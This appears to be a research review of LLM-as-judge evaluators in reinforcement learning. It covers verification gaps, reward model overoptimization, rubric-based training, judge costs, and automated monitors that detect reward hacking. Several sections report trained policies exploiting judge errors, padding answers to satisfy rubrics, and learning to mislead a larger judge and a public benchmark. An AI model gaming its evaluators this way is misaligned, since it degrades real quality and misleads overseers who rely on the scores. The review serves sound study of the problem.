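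An evaluator that accepts 83% of wrong answers has a Youden's index of at most 0.17. By Rad and colleagues' formula, a policy that gets half its answers right would then learn at about 30% of the speed it would with a perfect evaluator, even if the evaluator's errors were random. The errors are probably not random, since Zhou and colleagues looked at examples and found that strong models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of a solution, while weak models contradict themselves in ways the judge can notice.

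*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models miss small errors in otherwise correct solutions. As a policy improves at a task, it probably makes more mistakes of this kind, so a judge that works early in training could become less reliable even if the policy never learns to exploit it.

Better explanations don't seem to solve the problem. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their answers help a rater tell right answers from wrong ones. Across seven models and five benchmarks, larger size and further training made the answers much more accurate, but the explanations were no more helpful to raters, and sometimes less helpful, particularly for wrong answers. Adding relevant outside information to the explanations helped, but changing their style or expressed confidence didn't.

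Most models in these experiments are now well behind the strongest available, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The comparison between weak and strong generators is more likely to hold, because Song and colleagues found the same pattern in older models.

### How much solving ability a judge needs

If judging required the same ability as solving, better solvers would always be better judges. Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were generally better judges on questions of medium difficulty, where judging accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own success rate. On hard mathematics problems, however, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and on hard reasoning questions it was below the 50% expected from guessing.

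One likely reason is that judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are grading. Their own answers are more often wrong on hard questions, so they reject more correct answers.

Using a much stronger judge helped least when the answers came from a strong model or the questions were very easy or very hard. In those cases, GPT-4o did little better than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, mainly because neither judge helped much. Judges were more useful with weaker generators. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, the gap between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models fell from 10.3 points to 2.5 when GPT-4o filtered the answers.

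Results for mathematical proofs are more favourable to small judges. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that the smallest and largest models it tested differed by only about 10% in balanced accuracy, even though larger models can solve harder problems. The smaller models were up to 25% less consistent in their verdicts. A developer might be able to reduce this inconsistency by averaging several verdicts, but that would use some of the computation saved by choosing a small judge.

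*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that explicit criteria also help, which fits the results of training with checklists and rubrics. But judges still make errors when given explicit criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined mistakes by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, all much newer than the models Zhou and colleagues used. These judges sometimes treated partial evidence as meeting a whole criterion, and sometimes required particular wording or reasoning that the criterion didn't mention.

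The three judges usually made different mistakes. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. The paper concludes that the mistakes depend more on the judge than on the difficulty of the criterion. If so, a majority vote among several judges should remove many of the mistakes, but not those the judges share.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

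Part of the confusion comes from using one name for several gaps. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three. A computational gap exists when finding a solution takes more work than checking it, as with Hamiltonian cycles. An aesthetic gap exists when someone can recognise good writing or art but can't make it. A factual gap exists when someone can recognise a fact but can't recall it, such as a name they know is right when they hear it. Davidson and colleagues think *The Generative AI Paradox* tested a different class of task from factual knowledge, so its result needn't conflict with theirs.

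To control how often a model had seen a fact, they invented 150 facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease. They trained models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact. They then tested whether each model could produce the answer, and whether it could accept the right answer and reject a wrong one.

All the models learned to verify the facts before they could recall them. With too little exposure to a fact, a model could do neither. With more exposure, it could verify the fact but not recall it, and with enough, most models could do both. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because recall collapsed while the ability to verify declined more slowly.

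Verification was less reliable when a fact changed. After training on a new answer, the models gave that answer when asked, but they accepted both the old and new answers as correct. In medicine, a judge with this weakness might approve a treatment that doctors had stopped recommending.

Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on real events from 2002 to 2024. They chose stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, which the web covers to very different degrees. To correct for guessing, they subtract the accuracy a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. If $\alpha$ is the share of proposed answers that are wrong, the corrected score is

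$$U'_V = (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha\,(1-f) - \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$$

When 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, for example, a judge has to be more than 90% accurate to score above zero.

The models showed the same three stages with real events as with invented facts. They could both recall and verify recent, well-covered events, but with older or less-covered ones they could often only verify, or do neither. They never fully learned the lottery numbers for any year. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the right score 50% of the time, accepted it when shown it 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong score 88% of the time.

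Suppose two people disagree about one of those scores and one of them is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 about each claimed score separately, it accepts only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. More reasoning made little difference to how well the models recalled or verified these facts.

This is good evidence for a gap on factual questions, but in this test somebody else supplies the right answer. In training, the candidates come from the policy, so a judge's ability to recognise a fact helps only if the policy sometimes states it. The difficulty of judging also depends on the wrong candidates. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a model can more easily reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London", and a policy's own mistakes are likely to be plausible.

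### The missing gap on Natural Questions

Song and colleagues found that Qwen-2 models were barely better at checking factual answers than at producing them. They tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. The largest model answered 41% correctly, but having each model filter its own answers changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that a model needs the same knowledge to check a fact as to recall it.

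Davidson and colleagues offer another explanation, that the models may have seen the facts in Natural Questions so often that they could recall them as well as they could recognise them. This can't be the whole explanation, since a model that had seen all the facts that often should answer more than 41% of the questions correctly. The explanation would fit the results better if the model had seen most of the facts either very often or hardly at all.

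The difference in method could also explain the result. Davidson and colleagues gave the model a right answer to recognise, while Song and colleagues filtered answers the model had produced. If a model can recognise a fact but never produces it, a gap appears under the first method but not the second. Neither experiment shows how much each explanation contributes.

### Which tasks are easier to check

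Lu and colleagues compared nine benchmarks and found larger gains for Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems than for tests of general or scientific knowledge. A judge can check a finished Sudoku grid against the rules, but it has to compare a bare factual answer with something it already knows. The evidence from AIME, one of the mathematics sets, is less certain because some models may have seen similar problems in training.

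Language models can struggle with checks that are easy in theory. Song and colleagues tested models on Sudoku puzzles with four rows and four columns, which a few lines of code can check perfectly. The Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and using its own checks to filter its answers added 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. Song and colleagues think most models had seen examples of mathematics being checked during training, but not of Sudoku being checked.

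Matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third, produced smaller gains. There is a shortcut for checking the product, although Lu and colleagues say there is none. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that a computer can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product has at least a one-half chance of failing each test, so it is very unlikely to pass a few dozen. For large matrices this takes far less work than multiplying again, but a judge has to know the method and use it.

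Programs also vary in how hard they are to check. Wei notes that reading someone else's data-processing code to confirm that it works can take as long as writing it, though good tests avoid most of that work.

There is less evidence for writing and open-ended proofs, because researchers need to know which judgements are right before they can measure a judge. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues), a benchmark for checking such proofs step by step, took more than 500 hours of human labour to build. Writing has no agreed right answer. Swamy and colleagues' experiments with summaries suggest a gap between checking and producing them, but they measured it through the resulting policies.

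Medical advice depends heavily on facts, so a judge may recognise a correct warning that it wouldn't have given itself. This helps less when the answer omits the warning. If an answer about taking ibuprofen with an ACE inhibitor doesn't mention kidney damage, the judge has to recall that risk to notice the omission, unless a rubric names it.

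## Whether an evaluator stays accurate when a model is trained against it

The judges in those tests graded fixed sets of answers. During training, the score rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the evaluator's mistakes, so researchers need another, better evaluator to tell the two apart.

People could provide that check, but tracking quality across many training runs takes a very large number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they treated as always right. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used the labels to train and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

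They did this with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. Best-of-n leaves the policy itself unchanged, but a larger $n$ searches harder for responses that the proxy likes. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

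$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

so picking the best of 16 responses gives a divergence of 1.8, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

### The rise and fall of the real score

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast the policy improves early on, and $\beta$ describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both constants differ between methods. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising after the peak, so it can't be used to tell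 when training should stop.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, which makes the curve more convincing than one fitted after all the results were known.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant in reinforcement learning. The peak was therefore higher and came later, but a decline still followed it. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1, reducing $\beta$ from 1/2 to 1/3 puts the peak 2.7 times as far from the starting policy and makes the best gain 1.8 times as large.

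Gao and colleagues think the decline in the gold score comes mostly from responses unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores still raises the average gold score, though by less than it raises the average proxy score. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. The penalty had an effect similar to stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

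### How many labels a reward model needs

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data helped. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. They found no clear formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large set of possible responses whose true qualities are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random share $p$ of the responses relevant. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$, the average gain in quality can't exceed

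$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once the labels set it, further optimisation can't raise it. Using one more unit of divergence then takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. If $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 11%.

The assumption of independence understates the value of labels, because it means a comparison gives no information about similar responses. Even so, the predicted pattern appeared in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, and one based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Aouad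 and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training one, so the law remains untested for reinforcement learning.

Collecting more labels is therefore an expensive way for a developer to make a reward model withstand more optimisation. A modest number may be enough to train a useful evaluator, as Swamy and colleagues' results on summaries suggested, but each further improvement takes many more labels than the last.

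### Searching against imperfect tests

Search can expose an evaluator's mistakes even if the policy never learns from the scores. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. They used HumanEval, which has short programming problems with a few tests each, and then ran the passing programs on HumanEval+, which adds many more hidden tests.

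If a wrong program can pass the tests, making more attempts doesn't make the program that finally passes more likely to be correct. Weaker models also wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For several models, the passing programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so those models couldn't have matched its accuracy even with unlimited computation.

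Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts when a wrong program does harm, as a hidden bug might. With a value of 1 for a correct program and a penalty of up to 8 for a wrong one, the best number was often below 10, even if computation was free, and zero for some weak models. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

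This can be consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges miss more of the mistakes made by strong models. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how many wrong answers a model writes, as the earlier calculation of false positives showed. A weak model can therefore have a larger share of wrong answers among those accepted, even if the evaluator catches a larger share of its mistakes. The evaluators also differ, since a fixed set of tests doesn't become more lenient because a program is well written.

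Stroebl and colleagues point out that a proof checker avoids the problem because it never accepts a wrong proof. An evaluator that rejects some right answers matters less, since the model can try again. They also warn that developers who build training data from passing answers will include the mistakes the tests missed.

### Rubric training with a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether rubrics and newer judges avoid the decline that Gao and colleagues found with GPT-3-era reward models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy in medicine and science, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and all other settings identical. The judges differed more in science than in medicine. On science responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited a criterion in 19.8% of its verdicts, compared with 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

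Their reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from different developers and so are less likely to all share a weakness. Each judge agreed with the majority of the panel, or with the other two judges when those two agreed, on about 95% to 97% of verdicts.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They calculated the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel judges rejected.

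| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These figures are conservative because they count a credit as mistaken only when all three reject it. The share can rise because the policy is exploiting more mistakes at each step, or because real improvements become rarer while mistaken credits arrive at the same rate. Either way, the weak judge's score had become a poor guide, because it kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off.

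HealthBench provides a check that uses neither the training judges nor the panel. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its improvement. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

A flawed judge can still be useful. Judging from these numbers, the policy started at about 0.23, so it was still clearly better at the end of the weak-judge run. At its peak, the improvement with the weak judge was about 70% of that with the strong judge. The comparison rests on one training run per judge, and HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it may miss faults that rubrics tend to omit.

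### The mistakes that judges repeat

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. A language model described the reason for each, and they sorted the reasons into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. A judge might give full credit for asking about kidney disease when the criterion also requires asking about other medicines.
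- In 34.6%, the judge treated something the response had left out as if it were there. It might infer a warning about kidney damage from advice to "be careful" with ibuprofen.
- In 29.4%, the match was too loose. The judge might accept a warning about stomach bleeding because it also concerns the drug's side effects.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Those proportions also hardly changed during training or between medicine and science. The policies could apparently exploit ordinary errors in applying criteria, without needing to find an unusual flaw. Splitting criteria that have several parts might therefore help with any judge, although the researchers didn't test this.

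### A signal for when to stop

Running a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten responses to each of 300 test questions. For each response $o$, they calculated the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) twice, with the rubric in the prompt and without it, and took the difference:

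$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o)\,\big]$$

This number is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write when given the rubric.

In all four runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. Under the weak judges, $\Delta$ peaked partway through and then levelled off or fell. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so a developer could not have used it to tell when to stop.

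Stopping at the right time mainly saved computation, with a smaller benefit to quality. In the medical runs with the weak judge, training to the end lowered the panel score by between 0.45% and 1.81% from its best point, while using $\Delta$ to decide when to stop lowered it by at most 0.13%. $\Delta$ is useful only if the rubric is worth following, and it can't reveal a fault that the rubric leaves out.

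In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 from the panel in medicine and 0.65 in science when the rubric was in its prompt. No trained policy scored that well without the rubric. The model could already write most of what the criteria asked for, and mainly lacked the knowledge of what to include. This supports the view that a rubric can contain much of what makes a task difficult, at least when difficulty means how hard the rubric is to satisfy.

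### Small judges that copy a larger one

If strong judges are too expensive, a developer might train a small one to imitate them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold model. It scored responses to everyday requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores. Some of the small judges learned to score immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the larger judge's written reasoning and then being rewarded for accurate scores.

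They measured how well the judges agreed with the larger judge on a fixed test set, then used the judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. "Traces" are the larger judge's written reasoning.

| Small judge | Agreement on the test set | Score the larger judge gave the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
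| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the larger judge | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without traces | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on traces | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on traces | 85.9 | High |

The judges with the highest and lowest agreement in the table led to opposite results, and the one with the lowest agreement produced the better policy. Every policy eventually earned nearly full marks from the judge that trained it. Among judges that didn't reason, using a larger one delayed the decline and raised the peak, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but every such run ended in severe reward hacking. Test-set agreement was probably a poor guide because the test responses resembled the judges' training data, and a policy may write very different responses after a thousand steps.

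But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs behind the high scores in the last two rows, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the larger judge as well. Changing the judge's instructions to address the problem didn't fix it. One policy with 8 billion parameters also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, ahead of several much stronger models.

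The small judges may have learned the larger judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A policy trained against a small judge could then find outputs that also fool the larger one, without ever training against it. This would explain why the traces mattered so much. It would also weaken the evidence from any experiment that uses a single model as its gold standard, including this one, because a high gold score can itself result from hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel offers more protection because a response has to fool models from three developers, but Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may share weaknesses with the training judges.

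### Why some errors are found sooner

In a normal training run, a judge has many weaknesses and nobody knows them all. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known weaknesses in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A 27-billion-parameter judge scored each response with a rubric, and the response received a bonus of 0.5 if it had one chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a particular layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on each bonus separately, once for following instructions and once for medical conversations.

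The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. It started after 68 steps when the bonus rewarded blessings in medical conversations, but only after 460 and 478 steps when the bonus rewarded self-praise. The bonus was the same size each time, so the difference came from the features it rewarded.

The researchers explain the timing with an odds ratio, which compares how often a feature appears in successful responses with how often it appears in unsuccessful ones. A value of 1 means no association. Blessings had a ratio of 1.02 in medical conversations early in training, while self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57. Features that appeared more often in failed responses took longer to spread, presumably because the rubric score favored responses without them. An evaluator's error is therefore likely to do harm sooner if it rewards a feature that good responses also tend to contain.

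The size of the damage varied too. Without any bonus, training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for blessings, the score rose only to 43.2, and with the bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. Both are lower than the score without a bonus, so a weakness can do harm even when it is discovered late.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking, without access to the hidden bonus. It compares early and late responses, suggests a feature that might be spreading, and looks for the step where the spread began. Over the six runs, its best version missed the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined one step at a time, each failed to raise an alert in three of the six runs. Real judges have several overlapping weaknesses, which will probably make the search harder.

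### What a judge costs to run

A judge has to grade every response the policy writes, so running it can take more compute than building it. Liu and colleagues trained policies on four machines with eight A100 processors each, and ran the reasoning judge on four identical machines. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge and the policy each used about 3,840 processor-hours. Based on the training times they report, building a reasoning judge took very roughly 800 to 1,500 processor-hours, not counting the labels from the larger model.

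Most of the expense comes from the reasoning. The researchers trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge to reason at different lengths:

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens per verdict | Agreement with the larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge showed worse reward hacking. In a run with as many responses as DeepSeek's, the low-effort judge would write about 230 million tokens and the high-effort judge about 5.2 billion.

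Comparing responses in pairs takes even more computation. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Liu and colleagues found that training with a judge that compares pairs took about six times as long as training with one that scores responses individually.

It is hard to call the judge computationally simpler than the policy, because it was about the same size and needed as much hardware as the policy's own training. A reward model that outputs only a number needs far less computation, but the judges that gave an immediate score were the ones that led to policies that got worse.

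### How much a stronger judge helps

A larger judge helps up to a point. *RANGER* (2026) trained an agent to find information in a graph of linked facts, using a language model to score the paths the agent took. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the agent did worse than an existing method. It did much better with a 24-billion-parameter judge, but only slightly better still with a 128-billion-parameter one. The smallest judge also gave the most generous scores, which fits the pattern of weak judges giving too much credit.

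*QUBRIC* (2026), which designs questions and rubrics together, found no clear benefit from a stronger judge. Policies trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a leading commercial model were of similar quality. The paper's explanation is that a judge can apply its rubrics reliably without great general ability. If so, careful rubric design can replace some of the computation used for judging. However, a language model also graded the final policies and could have missed differences between them.

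Size alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical verdicts, almost as often as the version six times larger. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is bigger than GPT-OSS-20B, agreed on only 61.9% and wrongly credited a criterion in 37.1%. A developer could rule out a judge like that with a fixed test. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that finding the best of the judges that pass requires a trial training run.

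A judge also has to distinguish between the responses in a group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this by the share of response pairs that receive the same reward. If six of eight responses score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. GRPO can't use these scores to favor the best of the six, even if each score is accurate to the nearest step on the judge's scale. *QUBRIC*'s 235-billion-parameter judge did slightly better here, since it produced fewer groups in which all responses passed or all failed.

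### Whether a stronger policy needs a stronger judge

The few experiments that vary the size of the policy don't show that an evaluator must get stronger in step with the policy it grades. If it had to, evaluators could never stay simple for long. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a reward model with only 12 million. The larger policy gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model were similar.

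Mahmoud and colleagues found the same when they repeated the medical run with newer models, using GPT-4o-mini as judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the panel rejected about 39% of new credits at the start, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, so they still learned something from a judge of fixed quality.

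In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) used two policy sizes, as Gao and colleagues had, but a wider range of judges, to test whether a judge's own ability or its lead over the policy matters more. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on school mathematics problems, with judges that didn't see the right answers. In 12 combinations of policy and judge, the judges accepted more and more answers, but no policy's accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points. The larger policy improved by 5.4 points when rewards were based on the right answers.

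Judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. A larger gap in ability between judge and policy did not protect the judge for longer. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge in the pair with the larger gap was fooled 3.5 times sooner. But Haosen Wang acknowledges that 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of the gap. Even among judges of similar size (7 to 8 billion parameters), the level at which hacking stopped deepening ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 across three model families.

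There are still reasons to expect stronger policies to be harder to judge. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of the mistakes stronger policies make. In the experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the policy was slow to exploit the bonus for layout, probably because it produced the required layout only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy could presumably exploit that bonus sooner. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator, which theirs couldn't do. The policies in all these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest current models are much more capable.

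What the evidence shows more clearly is that the accuracy a judge needs depends on how far training moves the policy. Gao and colleagues suggest dividing that distance into $k$ stages and training a new reward model on fresh human labels at each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage and the distances add up, the final gold score becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

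Using $k$ stages instead of one adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gain. Going from one stage to ten therefore adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. The number of reward models to train grows in proportion to $k$, and the number of labels to buy probably does too.

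## Whether a rubric or a test suite can state everything that matters

So far, judges have gone wrong by misapplying their criteria. Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly would reward only what the criteria cover, so a policy could raise its score while getting worse in some way nobody had written down. A better judge wouldn't fix this, because the criteria themselves are incomplete.

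To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had their reference panel of three models compare answers to 500 medical prompts, both with the rubric and without it. One set of answers came from the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and the other from the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

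When they had no rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy had learned to cover more of each topic, but almost everything else got worse. On the factual correctness scale, an answer with one or two false claims scores a 5 and an answer with three or four scores a 3, so the drop in score means very roughly one more false claim per answer.

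Part of the damage depends on the judge. In medicine, training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points, more than twice as much as training with the strong one. In science, the rating fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. But even in the best of the four runs, in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

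This makes the strong-judge policy's lasting gains on HealthBench less reassuring. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on its prompts, judges with a rubric again disagreed with judges without one, though the disagreement was weaker.

### Why faults are harder to list than merits

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 of the medical criteria by what each one checks. Criteria that a response can meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a list, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details, carried only 8.6%. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria about including something to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met of those about avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about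 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The criteria came from RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics that language models wrote. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, print one medical rubric from it. The question is at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, and one sentence could answer it. The rubric has 16 criteria. One requires a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", another a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and another the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Two call for a short answer that keeps to the age range, but a policy can meet each of the other 14 by adding text.

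A better rubric writer could leave out the silly requirements, but would still find faults harder to list than merits. A good answer about ibuprofen and ACE inhibitors needs only a few warnings, and a doctor can name them in advance. But an answer can go wrong in many more ways. It might misstate a dose, cite a study that doesn't exist, confuse ACE inhibitors with another class of drug, or put the important warning in the tenth paragraph. The doctor can list some of these faults, but can't know which ones the policy will produce.

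A general criterion, such as "the answer contains no medically incorrect statements", covers every false claim, but to apply it the judge has to check each claim against what it knows about medicine, just as it would without a rubric. So the expert who writes a rubric can do much of the judge's work of deciding what an answer should include, but much less of the work of finding its errors. The case for simple judges is therefore weaker for tasks where most of the harm comes from errors.

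Longer answers are also more likely to contain a false claim. Suppose each claim in an answer independently has a 5% chance of being false. An answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim. If the number of claims grows as much as the length of the answers did, to 28, the chance is 76%. The longer answer will usually still score higher under a rubric that mostly rewards answers for what they include.

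Giving faults more weight might not be enough. With equal weight on the two kinds of criteria, the policy's score would still have risen by about 6 points, because the criteria about faults barely reflected the decline that the judges saw without a rubric. A policy trained on the new weights might have behaved differently, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train one. They suggest trying different weights or adding criteria against particular faults next.

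Their explanation therefore rests on correlations. As training progressed, answers to the same prompt met more of the inclusion criteria and became longer. Meeting the criteria about faults was almost unrelated to length. We would expect this pattern if the rubrics were causing the padding, but it doesn't rule out another cause.

The graders were also language models. In the comparison without a rubric, their instructions were to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it partly predetermines the preference for the untrained model. Nobody asked doctors or patients which answers they preferred. The evidence that the two methods disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence that training made the answers worse.

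### Writing down what the evidence permits

Sometimes a rubric rewards the wrong conclusion. The rubric for the ivermectin question, for example, gave full marks for a probability of 0.0%. Of the eleven models that Qin and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5 wrote the rubrics that rewarded unsupported answers least often, and GPT-5.4-mini wrote those that rewarded them most often. The prompt for writing the rubrics did not indicate that a question might be unanswerable.

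Whether a rubric failed depended heavily on why the question had no answer. None of the rubrics written by three Claude models failed when the documents contradicted a premise of the question, but between 52% and 60% failed when the documents contained too little evidence. A model can find a contradiction in the text, but it has to work out what the conclusion would require before it can notice that evidence is missing.

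Forgetfulness explains only some of this. Qin and colleagues added a generic instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, then had three models write new rubrics for the 45 hardest questions. The number of rubrics that an answer could exploit fell from 16 to 10 for Claude Opus 5, from 19 to 16 for GPT-5.6-sol and from 30 to 22 for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was larger than chance would easily produce.

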